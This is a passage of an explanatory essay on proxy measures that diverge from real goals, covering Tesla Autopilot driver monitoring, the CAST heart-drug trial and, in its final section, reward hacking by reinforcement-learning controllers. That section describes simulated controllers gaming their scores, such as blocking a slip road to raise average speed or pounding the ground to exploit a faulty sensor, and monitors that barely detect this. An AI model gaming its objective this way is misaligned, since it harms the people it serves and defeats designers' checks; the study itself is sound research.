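Autopilot also discouraged drivers from taking part in the steering. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the wheel resisted when a driver tried to adjust the car's path, and that Autosteer then switched off. Other makers' systems paused and resumed by themselves. Tesla's system therefore counted a small force on the wheel as attention but switched Autosteer off in response to a larger one. NHTSA found 55 crashes in which the driver seemed to have switched it off without realising, while the cruise control kept the car moving. Of these crashes, 43 happened less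 than five seconds after Autosteer switched off.

### Cameras that follow the eyes and head

A more direct measure is where the driver is looking. A small camera on the steering column or near the mirror films the driver's face, usually under infrared light so it also works at night. Software estimates the direction of the head or eyes, and the car warns drivers who look away from the road for too long. Cadillac's 2018 CT6 tracked the driver's head this way, and Toyota had already put eye tracking in some Lexus cars.

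Tesla resisted camera monitoring for longer, and began using a cabin camera to detect inattention only in 2021. When the Wall Street Journal reported in 2018 that the company had rejected eye tracking partly because of its cost, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that Tesla had rejected it because it was ineffective. In a 2019 interview, Musk argued that monitoring would soon be pointless because a person adds little to a system that is much safer than people are. That may be true of such a system, but Autopilot needed an attentive driver because it could not reliably detect a lorry crossing its path.

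Gaze corrects the two most obvious errors of torque, but it leaves others:

| Driver | Torque rule | Gaze rule |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the road, hands in lap | Rejects | Accepts |
| Reads a phone, one hand on the wheel | Accepts | Rejects |
| Looks ahead, thinking about a phone call | Accepts | Accepts |
| Sees a hazard but expects the car to brake | Accepts | Accepts |

The NTSB distinguishes between taking one's eyes, hands and mind off driving. A camera can miss that a driver's mind is off driving, and research that the NTSB cites found that even hands-free devices significantly impair drivers.

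In track experiments published in 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo tested the situation in the table's last row. Seventy-six people supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for about half an hour, with reminders that kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one of the 76 drove into it while looking straight at it, many because they expected the car to avoid it. Combining torque and gaze would not have identified those drivers beforehand.

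Drivers can also learn to satisfy a camera check, for example by looking up at regular intervals or holding a phone close to their line of sight. This is harder than hanging a weight on the wheel, and looking up gives them a chance to notice a hazard. Gaze is a better proxy partly because the easiest way to satisfy it is to do some of what the safety rule requires.

### Tesla's crash-rate argument

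Tesla's main defence has been its overall safety record. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2019), the company said that "drivers using Autopilot remain safer than those operating without assistance", based on billions of miles of driving.

The comparison depends on where people use Autopilot. Suppose that cars crash once per million miles on motorways and three times per million on other roads, and that Autopilot doesn't change either rate. If 90% of the miles driven with Autopilot are on motorways, compared with 30% of the miles driven without it, the overall rates are 1.2 crashes per million miles with Autopilot and 2.4 without. Autopilot would appear twice as safe despite having no effect on crashes.

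The crash count is also incomplete. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives data on crashes in which an airbag or similar device fires, but airbags fire in only 18% of crashes reported to US police. Tesla can miss even severe crashes if the car's antenna is damaged or there is no mobile signal. These gaps make the size of any safety benefit from Autopilot uncertain, though they don't show that it is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Even if Autopilot does reduce crashes, it would still be unclear how many of the remaining ones better monitoring could prevent.

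NHTSA instead asked whether an attentive driver could have avoided particular crashes. It reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, and set aside 377 because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not relevant. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 14 people died. NHTSA could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these 211 crashes. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them, and at least ten in 19. The drivers had crashed "despite fulfilling" Tesla's criteria for engagement, so there were many false acceptances.

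### The 2023 recall and the review of its remedy

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US cars, covering every model it had built with Autopilot. The company accepted that its controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* says the remedy adds controls and alerts without disabling Autosteer. The update enlarged the warnings on some models and increased monitoring just after activation and near traffic lights and stop signs. It also suspended Autopilot for a week after repeated forced disengagements.

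NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened a review of whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes in updated cars and the agency's preliminary tests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) reports 20 such crashes, including nine frontal ones. When testers obscured the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and updated software in when the warnings began, so a driver who covered the lens might have been back under the old rule.

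One change was an optional setting that made an accidental steering override switch off the cruise control as well, so that the car would slow noticeably. Owners of recalled cars had to turn this setting on themselves, and could turn it off again while driving. By the end of 2025, 98.8% of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure measures how many cars received the software, which is only a proxy for how many drivers pay attention.

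### Ratings, rules and texting in 2025 and 2026

Since July 2026, EU law has required every new car sold to have a system that monitors the driver's gaze and warns a distracted driver. At higher speeds, the warning must come after the driver has looked down for about three and a half seconds. The United States had no standard for driver monitoring in 2020, when the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop one and make it compulsory.

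Safety ratings differ in what they test. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated systems, including whether they monitored both the driver's gaze and hands. It rated 11 "poor", including both of Tesla's, which were running software from before the recall. NHTSA's programme has since added tests of pedestrian braking, lane keeping and blind-spot systems. The 2026 Model Y was the first car to pass, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*. Those tests assess what the car does, so a pass is little evidence that its driver is watching.

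Tesla has relaxed the rule for Full Self-Driving (FSD), its more capable paid package, which is still a Level 2 system and uses the cabin camera to track the driver's eyes. Electrek reported that when someone asked Musk in December 2025 whether the latest version allowed texting at the wheel, he answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Texting while driving is illegal in almost every US state, and Fortune (2025) noted that the Model Y manual still tells drivers not to use a phone with Autopilot on. Even when the camera correctly detects that a driver is looking down, the software may not issue a warning.

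A driver who is texting relies on the car's warnings to know when to take over. In March 2026, NHTSA stepped up an investigation into whether FSD can give those warnings in poor visibility. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA says that the system may fail to detect that it can no longer see well enough, and so may not warn the driver properly.

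## Drugs that corrected the heart trace and raised deaths: the CAST trial

Tesla's crash rates could not show whether Autopilot made driving safer, because drivers chose when to switch it on. Medical researchers can avoid that problem by assigning treatments at random, as the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) did in the late 1980s. It tested drugs that doctors already prescribed widely because they removed extra heartbeats from a patient's heart trace. One of the drugs had already had this effect in every patient in the comparison. Those who then took encainide or flecainide died more than twice as often as those who took a placebo.

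The count of extra beats was a surrogate endpoint, a marker that researchers measure in place of the outcome patients care about. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, describe the outcomes that matter as how patients "feel, function, and survive". Using extra beats in place of survival relied on the domain assumption that lowering the count also lowers the risk of sudden death.

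### Why extra beats looked dangerous

A ventricular extra beat starts in one of the heart's lower chambers before the next normal beat is due. Many healthy people have them without noticing, but frequent ones after a heart attack are linked to a higher risk of death. Bigger, Weld and Rolnitzky (1982), in *Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?*, analysed 24-hour heart recordings from 430 patients, 63 of whom died of heart disease within a year of their heart attack. Patients with at least ten extra beats an hour were 2.6 times as likely to die as the rest.

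Patients with frequent extra beats often also had a weak left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood around the body, so the same damage might have caused both the beats and the deaths. But Bigger and colleagues found that the beats still predicted death after adjusting for the other risk factors they had measured. *Risk Stratification and Survival after Myocardial Infarction* (Lester, Moss and colleagues, 1983) found the same in 866 patients.

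The mechanism was also plausible. An extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, in which the lower chambers quiver instead of pumping, and the patient soon dies unless given an electric shock. Bigger and colleagues wrote that drugs could control about 90% of these arrhythmias, but that no definitive trial had shown whether doing so saved lives.

A small 1980 trial of another drug, lorcainide, might have given an early warning, but the researchers did not publish it until 1993, after CAST. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that after six weeks, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients with recordings had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But 9 of the 48 patients who started lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was "an effective anti-arrhythmic agent". The dead had no six-week recording, so the arrhythmia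 comparison left out the patients the drug might have killed, much as the A330's stall warning discarded its readings in a deep stall.

Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of how the US drug regulator, the FDA, came to accept the marker. The FDA and drug companies held a conference to decide whether trials had to count deaths or could count extra beats. The chairman, who had support from several companies, blocked critical discussion of the idea that suppressing extra beats saved lives. The FDA accepted the marker, although several of its staff acknowledged that suppression did not guarantee a benefit. Leefmann assumes, for the sake of argument, that Holman's account is correct.

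The FDA approved encainide and flecainide for life-threatening arrhythmias and for some milder ones that caused symptoms. Doctors also used the drugs to suppress harmless extra heartbeats. By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them, according to manufacturers' estimates that Maloney (1989) cites in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

### A trial of patients whose extra beats had gone

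CAST enrolled patients six days to two years after a heart attack. They had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. In a run-in period before random assignment, doctors openly gave each patient one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. To continue, a patient had to tolerate a drug that cut extra beats by at least 80% and short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%, according to the sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.

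By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the run-in, and 1,727 of them had met the standard and been randomly assigned. Because the run-in had already shown that the drugs suppressed these patients' extra beats, a failure to suppress them could not explain poor results among patients on the drugs.

The *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the result after an average of ten months. Of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The researchers stopped both drugs in April 1989. The final count in 1991, which NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarised, was slightly larger:

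| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

This is about one extra death for every 21 patients who took the drugs for ten months. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and new rhythm disturbances were about equally common in the two groups. A doctor would therefore have seen a cleaner heart trace and no additional warning signs in a patient whose risk of death had more than doubled. If the patient then died, the doctor could easily have blamed the earlier heart attack, so only a comparison with similar untreated patients could reveal the harm.

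Anyone a drug killed during the run-in died before random assignment, so the comparison did not count them. The researchers continued with moricizine alone in CAST-II, which also stopped early. That trial also compared patients during their first two weeks of treatment, when 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, against 3 of 660 without it. The original trial may therefore have missed some of the harm from starting encainide and flecainide.

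Nobody knows how many people the drugs killed outside the trial. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats an estimate of over 50,000 deaths from flecainide. At the trial's rate, there would be about 9,700 extra deaths in ten months among 200,000 people taking either drug, so reaching 50,000 would take more than four years. Many people taking the drugs had other heart conditions, for which the risk may have been lower.

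*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts that CAST justified the warning against flecainide for patients with a previous heart attack and a weakened left ventricle, but argues that doctors have wrongly extended that warning to very different kinds of heart disease.

### Predicting harm and causing it

A marker can predict death without causing it. If damaged heart muscle causes both extra beats and fatal arrhythmias, patients with more extra beats will die more often, but removing the beats will leave the damage in place. Statisticians call such a shared cause a confounder. Researchers can adjust for confounders they have measured, as Bigger and colleagues did, but not for unmeasured ones.

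Confounding could explain why the drugs failed to save lives, but the rise in deaths requires another path from the drugs to the outcome. Encainide and flecainide prevent many extra beats by slowing the electrical signal that spreads through the heart muscle. In muscle with scars or a poor blood supply, however, a slowed signal can start circling by returning to tissue that has had time to recover, which is one way a fatal arrhythmia begins. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths in CAST to scarring and poor blood supply, though the trial did not establish the mechanism.

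Maloney notes that beta blockers, another group of heart drugs, improved survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats. A rule that approved drugs based only on whether they suppressed extra beats would have wrongly accepted flecainide and could also have wrongly rejected a beta blocker.

Selecting drugs by their effect on a marker makes a mismatch more likely, because the selection favours anything that moves the marker, by whatever route. (Training a machine to raise a score applies the same kind of selection, usually much faster.)

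### Prentice's conditions

In April 1989, the month CAST stopped both drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published a strict definition of a surrogate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. A marker qualifies only if a valid test of the hypothesis that the treatment does not affect the marker is also a valid test of the hypothesis that the treatment does not affect the true outcome.

To make this checkable, Prentice gives two main conditions. Let λ(t) be the death rate at time t, S(t) the marker's history up to then, and x the treatment:

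λ(t | S(t), x) = λ(t | S(t))

λ(t | S(t)) ≠ λ(t)

The first equation means that among patients with the same marker history, the death rate is the same whichever treatment they received, so the marker captures the treatment's entire effect on the death rate. The second condition requires the marker to carry some information about the death rate. Prentice also excludes the case in which a treatment changes the marker in ways that exactly cancel out in the average risk. Later lists of conditions, such as the one in Molenberghs (2022) in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, add that the treatment must affect both the marker and the true outcome.

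When the marker and the outcome are both simply good or bad, the first condition gives a useful formula:

change in risk of death = (change in share of patients with a good marker) × (risk with a good marker − risk with a bad marker)

If a drug gives more patients a good marker, and a good marker goes with a lower risk of death, deaths should fall as long as the drug does no other harm. In CAST the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, but deaths rose. Unless having fewer extra beats is itself dangerous, the drugs must have raised the risk of death in some other way.

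The conditions apply to a marker and a treatment together. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to do so for drugs that lower cholesterol. Evidence that a marker works for one drug may not apply to another.

The first condition is hard to check in practice because doing so requires data on deaths with and without the treatment, and researchers used a surrogate to avoid waiting for those data. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how often anyone would find a marker that met the test.

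### The surrogate paradox in numbers

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a marker, a better marker goes with better outcomes, and the treatment still makes outcomes worse. The following invented figures show how this can happen:

| | 1,000 untreated patients | 1,000 treated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with few extra beats | 500 | 900 |
| Deaths among them | 10 (2%) | 63 (7%) |
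| Patients with many extra beats | 500 | 100 |
| Deaths among them | 30 (6%) | 12 (12%) |
| All deaths | 40 | 75 |

The drug greatly increases the number of patients with few extra beats, and in both columns those patients are less likely to die than patients with many. Someone who knew only the death rates of untreated patients would predict 24 deaths with the drug (2% of 900 plus 6% of 100). The actual number is 75, because the drug adds a risk that isn't reflected in the count of extra beats. Prentice's first condition fails because patients with few extra beats have a 2% risk of death without the drug and a 7% risk with it.

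It would be natural to think that a drug with no such side path is safe to judge by its marker. Yin and colleagues reproduce an invented example from earlier work in which even this is false. The drug affects survival only through the heart's rhythm, and there are two kinds of patient:

| | 30% of patients | 70% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with a normal rhythm | 98% | 99% |
| Survival with an abnormal rhythm | 0% | 98% |
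| Normal rhythm without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Normal rhythm with the drug | 79% | 99% |

Across all patients, the drug raises the share with a normal rhythm by 62 percentage points. Giving everyone a normal rhythm instead of an abnormal one would raise survival by 30 points. But the drug lowers survival by about 5 points, because it corrects the rhythm of people whose survival barely depends on it and disturbs the rhythm of some who would die without a normal one.

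This is why the statistician Tyler VanderWeele's checklist, described in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, covers more than side effects. It includes checking whether the treatment might harm patients by a route that bypasses the marker, whether confounding might explain the link between marker and outcome, and whether the treatment might change the marker in people other than those whose outcome depends on it.

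Ruling out harm takes less than Prentice's equality. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together exclude the paradox. Higher values of the marker must go with better outcomes, the treatment must shift the marker upwards across its whole range, and treated patients must do at least as well as untreated patients with the same marker value. With Y for the outcome, s for a marker value, and 1 and 0 for treated and untreated, the last condition is:

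P(Y₁ > y | S₁ = s) ≥ P(Y₀ > y | S₀ = s)

A treatment is therefore allowed to have benefits that the marker misses, but not harms. This works like a rule that errs on the side of safety, though someone still has to justify assuming that a new drug has no such harms before anyone knows how it affects deaths.

### Surrogates that held up

The case for surrogates is that waiting for deaths can take more than a decade, during which patients go without a drug that might help them. In early HER2-positive breast cancer, whose cells carry too much of a growth-promoting protein, it took about 13 years for 20% of patients to die, but only about 6 for 20% to have a recurrence or die (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022, *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*). A trial that uses disease-free survival, the time until either event, could finish in roughly half the time.

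Disease-free survival also passed a test that extra beats had never passed. Buyse and colleagues used eight randomised trials with 21,480 patients to compare each treatment's effect on disease-free survival with its effect on overall survival. After they excluded one outlying trial, the effects on disease-free survival accounted for 85% of the variation in the effects on overall survival (R² = 0.85).

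Pathological complete response, another breast cancer marker, failed this test even though it predicts individual patients' outcomes well. It means that pathologists find no invasive cancer in the tissue surgeons remove after drug treatment. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the rate of later cancer events or death of those without one. Yet a treatment's effect on the response rate explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those events.

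Part of the reason may be that patients with more treatable cancers do well on both measures, whichever drug they take. Doctors may also respond to the marker by giving stronger treatment to patients with remaining cancer. Those patients may then live as long as the others, so a drug with a lower response rate can produce the same survival.

A surrogate can also stop working. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progressed once predicted treatment effects on survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatments after progression weakened the link. The domain assumption had been reasonable for the older trials, but it no longer held as well after treatment changed.

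### What regulators accept, and what they ask for afterwards

*Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* summarises international guidance for drug trials, which lists three kinds of evidence for a surrogate: a plausible biological link, studies showing that the marker predicts the outcome, and trials showing that treatment effects on the marker correspond to effects on the outcome. Before CAST, the suppression of extra heartbeats had the first two kinds of evidence but not the third.

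The FDA can approve a drug on the basis of a surrogate in two ways. It can grant regular approval when it considers the surrogate's link to patients' outcomes well established. For serious diseases, it can grant accelerated approval when the surrogate is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA accepts complete response in breast cancer for accelerated approval, despite its poor record across trials. Buyse and colleagues call the FDA's position ambiguous as a judgement about the surrogate but defensible in clinical practice.

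The FDA can withdraw an accelerated approval if the confirmatory trial fails, as the Korean journalist 이병현 (2026) warns investors in *가속승인*. Companies used to have little reason to hurry a trial that could end sales of a product already on the market. Since a December 2022 change in the law, the FDA can require the trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

These obligations do not cover every approval based on a surrogate. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of the FDA's adult cancer approvals over the past two decades. Most were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogates. Regular approval does not automatically require a company to show later that patients live longer.

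One remedy is to count deaths even when a trial's main outcome is a surrogate measure. In August 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance recommending that randomised cancer trials assess overall survival for signs of harm. A trial may be too small or too short to prove that a drug prolongs life, but it can sometimes detect that a drug shortens it, as CAST did after ten months.

A bladder cancer treatment approved in November 2026 had evidence on both tumor response and survival. Caffrey (2026), in *FDA Approves Durvalumab Plus EV Before Surgery in Cisplatin-Ineligible MIBC*, reports that 45.1% of patients who received the drug combination had a complete response, compared with 9.6% of those who had surgery alone. After two years, 78.4% of the combination group and 69.4% of the surgery-only group were alive. The survival figures support using this combination, but they can't show that another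 drug with a high response rate will also prolong life.

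## Controllers trained to optimise a stand-in for safety

A learning controller, such as a program that doses insulin or drives a car, chooses among a vast number of possible behaviours and keeps whichever scores best, whereas a drug company chooses among a limited number of compounds. In one simulation of diabetes treatment, training covered 50 million dosing decisions, or about 475 years of treatment for one patient.

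The usual method is reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The controller follows a policy, a rule that turns sensor readings into actions using many adjustable numbers. A training program runs the policy, calculates a score (the "reward"), adjusts the numbers so that high-scoring actions become more likely, and repeats. The designer's goal affects training only through the score. The score is therefore a proxy objective, which training maximises in place of the intended goal. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the intended goal.

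Designers usually pick a proxy because it rises and falls with the goal in the behaviour they have seen. Training then moves the controller towards behaviour they haven't seen. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, warns that a reward that is accurate on existing records may not stay reliable after that change. Training favours any behaviour that raises the score, just as selecting drugs by a marker favours any drug that improves the marker.

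### Three settings for a heater

Suppose a room has a gas heater and a vent, and a controller chooses one of three settings each night. Its score is the reading of an accurate thermometer. The harm is illness caused by cold or by the carbon monoxide that builds up when the vent is shut. The figures are invented.

| Setting | Share of nights when residents choose | Score (°C) | Illnesses per 1,000 nights |
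|---|---|---|---|
| Heater off | 50% | 12 | 10 |
| Heater on, vent open | 49% | 18 | 2 |
| Heater on, vent shut | 1% | 22 | 50 |

An engineer who studied the residents' records would find that warmer nights are healthier, with a correlation of 0.49 between temperature and freedom from illness. The average illness rate is 6.5 per 1,000 nights. But a controller that tries all three settings and keeps the highest-scoring one will shut the vent every night, which raises the illness rate to 50 per 1,000 nights.

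The correlation came from comparing the first two settings, which make up 99% of the records. A search that never tried the third setting would have chosen the second, which is the safest of the three.

### Insulin for a simulated patient

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose dangerously high, and too much can make the patient lose consciousness. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained controllers on a simulated patient who eats meals and wears a glucose monitor with noisy readings. Every five minutes, the controller receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and decides how much insulin to give.

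The proxy objective was a medical measure of the risk from unhealthy glucose levels. The true objective was the total expected cost to a patient who struggles to pay, with an emergency visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Larger neural networks lowered the risk further than smaller ones but used more insulin, and the total cost rose. At those prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so a controller that uses more extra insulin than that for each visit it prevents raises the patient's total cost.

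Many people would accept a safer treatment that costs more. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same simulator with the roles reversed, which makes a clearer safety case. The true objective is the patient's health risk, and the proxy prioritises saving money on insulin. The comparison controller imitates a conventional insulin-dosing algorithm, and under its behaviour the proxy and the true objective were positively correlated.

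After training on the proxy alone, the controller saved on insulin, but its health-risk score was 599,000, about eight times the conventional controller's 72,600.

The glucose monitor worked throughout, and its readings were among the controller's inputs. At Warsaw, the machine lacked a reading that could show the aircraft was on the ground. Here the controller had useful readings, but the objective gave the harm they showed too little weight. A better monitor would not have corrected this. (The "true" objective is also a formula applied to glucose levels, so it is a proxy for the patient's health, though a much better one.)

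### Traffic and an epidemic

Both groups also simulated a motorway where cars join from a slip road. The controller drives some of the cars. The true objective is to keep the average journey short, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. The trained controller stopped its car on the slip road and blocked everyone behind it.

If twenty cars on the motorway do 100 km/h while one car waits on the slip road, the average speed is about 95 km/h. If letting that car in slows all 21 to 90 km/h, the average is 90. A controller scored on average speed therefore does better by leaving the car on the slip road, even though that car never completes its journey.

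In the epidemic simulation, the controller receives daily test results and raises or lowers restrictions through five stages. The proxy includes health and economic costs but omits the political cost. Pan and colleagues found that a large network imposed restrictions before many signs of infection were visible, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The policy counts as reward hacking only because the true objective includes a penalty for unpopular measures, and a public health official might prefer it.

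The next table gives Laidlaw and colleagues' results as losses, so lower is better. The units differ between rows. "Known behaviour" is the policy the researchers started from, and the fourth column gives results with a penalty for departing from it.

| Simulation | Known behaviour | Trained on the proxy | Proxy with the best penalty | Trained on the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 72.6 | 599.0 | 47.6 | 43.4 |
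| Traffic | 2.28 | 57.4 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Epidemic | 12.3 | 29.6 | 10.2 | 2.7 |

### Better controllers can do more harm

Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies in four simulated settings. With five of the proxies, larger networks did worse on the true objective, and in four of those cases the decline was sudden. In the traffic simulation, for example, small networks learned to merge by slowing the other cars slightly, but networks beyond a certain size did not merge. An engineer who tested progressively larger controllers would have seen steady improvement up to that size.

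More training, finer control over actions, and better sensors could have the same effect. Increasing the rate of random testing in the epidemic simulation gave the controller more accurate information about infections, but its proxy score barely changed and its true score fell slightly.

A strong correlation between the proxy and the true objective did not prevent the problem. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation in only one of the cases where they measured it.

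They also tried to detect bad policies automatically, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, every detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, and one scored 45%.

Finding high-reward policies has since become easier. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) had language models design policies for the same insulin, traffic and epidemic tasks. The models needed far fewer trials than reinforcement learning and achieved substantially higher rewards on insulin and traffic. A designer can no longer count on a mistake in the objective going unexploited because the search is too weak to find it.

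Bad behaviour can come from poor training as well as from a wrong objective. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) gives a small example of both, using a simulated agent on a grid with pits. When falling into a pit earned a reward of 5, the agent learned to head for one, although a better plan was available. Heading for a pit was the best plan when the reward was raised to 20. The agent's behaviour looked the same in both cases, but better training can correct it only in the first. The second case needs a different objective.

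In physical machines, early tests may miss the problem because the exploit is hard to find. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) simulates a four-legged robot with a sensor fault modelled on real failures in motion sensors. When the robot moves fast and strikes the ground hard enough, the fault adds ten times the contact force to its reward. Random movement is unlikely to meet both conditions, so the first stage of training looks normal. After that, the robot can get far more reward by pounding the ground than by walking well.

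### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what would make a proxy safe under any search. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that moving from the first to the second raises the proxy score and lowers the true one:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

J is a policy's expected total reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

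Their main theorem applies when the number of situations and actions is finite, rewards depend only on the current situation and action, and the controller can choose actions at random with any probabilities. Under these conditions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if either the proxy or the true objective gives every policy the same score.

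In the proof, each policy is a point in a space whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function rises at a constant rate in a single direction. If the proxy rises in even a slightly different direction from the true reward, some small change in the frequencies increases the proxy and decreases the true reward. A controller that can adjust its frequencies freely can make that change. Restricting the search to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help, because it still leaves room for small changes in every direction.

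The paper's example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. Its proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. If the robot either always or never cleans a given room, this proxy is unhackable, meaning it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. The proxy can fail this test once the robot can clean a room on only some days. Cleaning just the attic on half of the days scores 0.5 on the proxy, while cleaning just the kitchen every day scores 0, even though that is twice as much cleaning.

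The theorem means that adding sensor readings makes a score safe to maximise freely only if the score then ranks every policy correctly. Restricting the controller's options can work with much less information. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list of policies that differ in what they do, there is a useful, unhackable proxy that does not exactly match the true ranking. In the heater example, bolting the vent open leaves two settings, and the thermometer ranks them correctly.

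Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It counts any pair of policies that the proxy ranks wrongly, even policies that no training run would reach, so a hackable proxy may cause no trouble in practice. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

### What happens to things the objective omits

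*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose objective covers only some of the attributes of the world that people value. People prefer more of each attribute, but limited resources mean that nobody can increase them all indefinitely.

Their first theorem is that if a robot settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from its score is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise its score, so it would not have settled.

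This need not be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can become arbitrarily large. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, when each extra unit of an attribute adds less and less value relative to the resources it takes. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

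Suppose a care robot divides ten hours a day between heating rooms, which a sensor measures, and checking on residents, which no sensor measures. Suppose also that the value of each activity is the square root of the hours spent on it.

| Hours heating | Hours checking | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

A robot that starts with one hour of heating and maximises the measured activity raises the total at first. Past five hours, each further hour of heating reduces the total while the measured activity keeps rising, so a short trial would have shown only the improvement.

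The same hazard affects rewards for robots that manipulate objects. *Physical AI* points out that a program can calculate the distance to an object from its position, but needs other evidence to determine whether something is clean. A reward based only on distance does not train a robot to keep anything clean.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that when there are too few sensors to cover everything, the designer should measure the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. If the robot doesn't waste resources, small improvements in a proxy built from those attributes will be real improvements. Eventually, something else will matter most, and the designer will have to change the proxy. For the care robot, this happens at five hours of heating. The designer needs to notice in time, so the robot must not change the world faster than people can respond.

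### Staying close to known behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee that doesn't require the proxy to rank every policy correctly. It starts from known behaviour, such as that of a conventional insulin controller, under which the proxy and the true objective have a positive correlation r. For any new policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

The theorem measures both gains in standard deviations under the known behaviour. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy differs from the known behaviour in how often it takes each action in each situation. It grows quickly when the new policy often does something that used to be rare. If the new policy does something that never happened before, χ² is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

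To prove the theorem, let P be the proxy reward and T the true reward, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the known behaviour. The part of P that T doesn't account for, P − rT, then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the behaviour can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So the new average of P can exceed r times the new average of T by at most √((1 − r²) χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

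For the heater, r is 0.49, and the formula gives:

| New behaviour | χ² | Guarantee, illnesses per 1,000 nights | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vent open every night | 1.04 | At least 0.9 fewer | 4.5 fewer |
| Vent shut every night | 99 | At most 78 more | 43.5 more |

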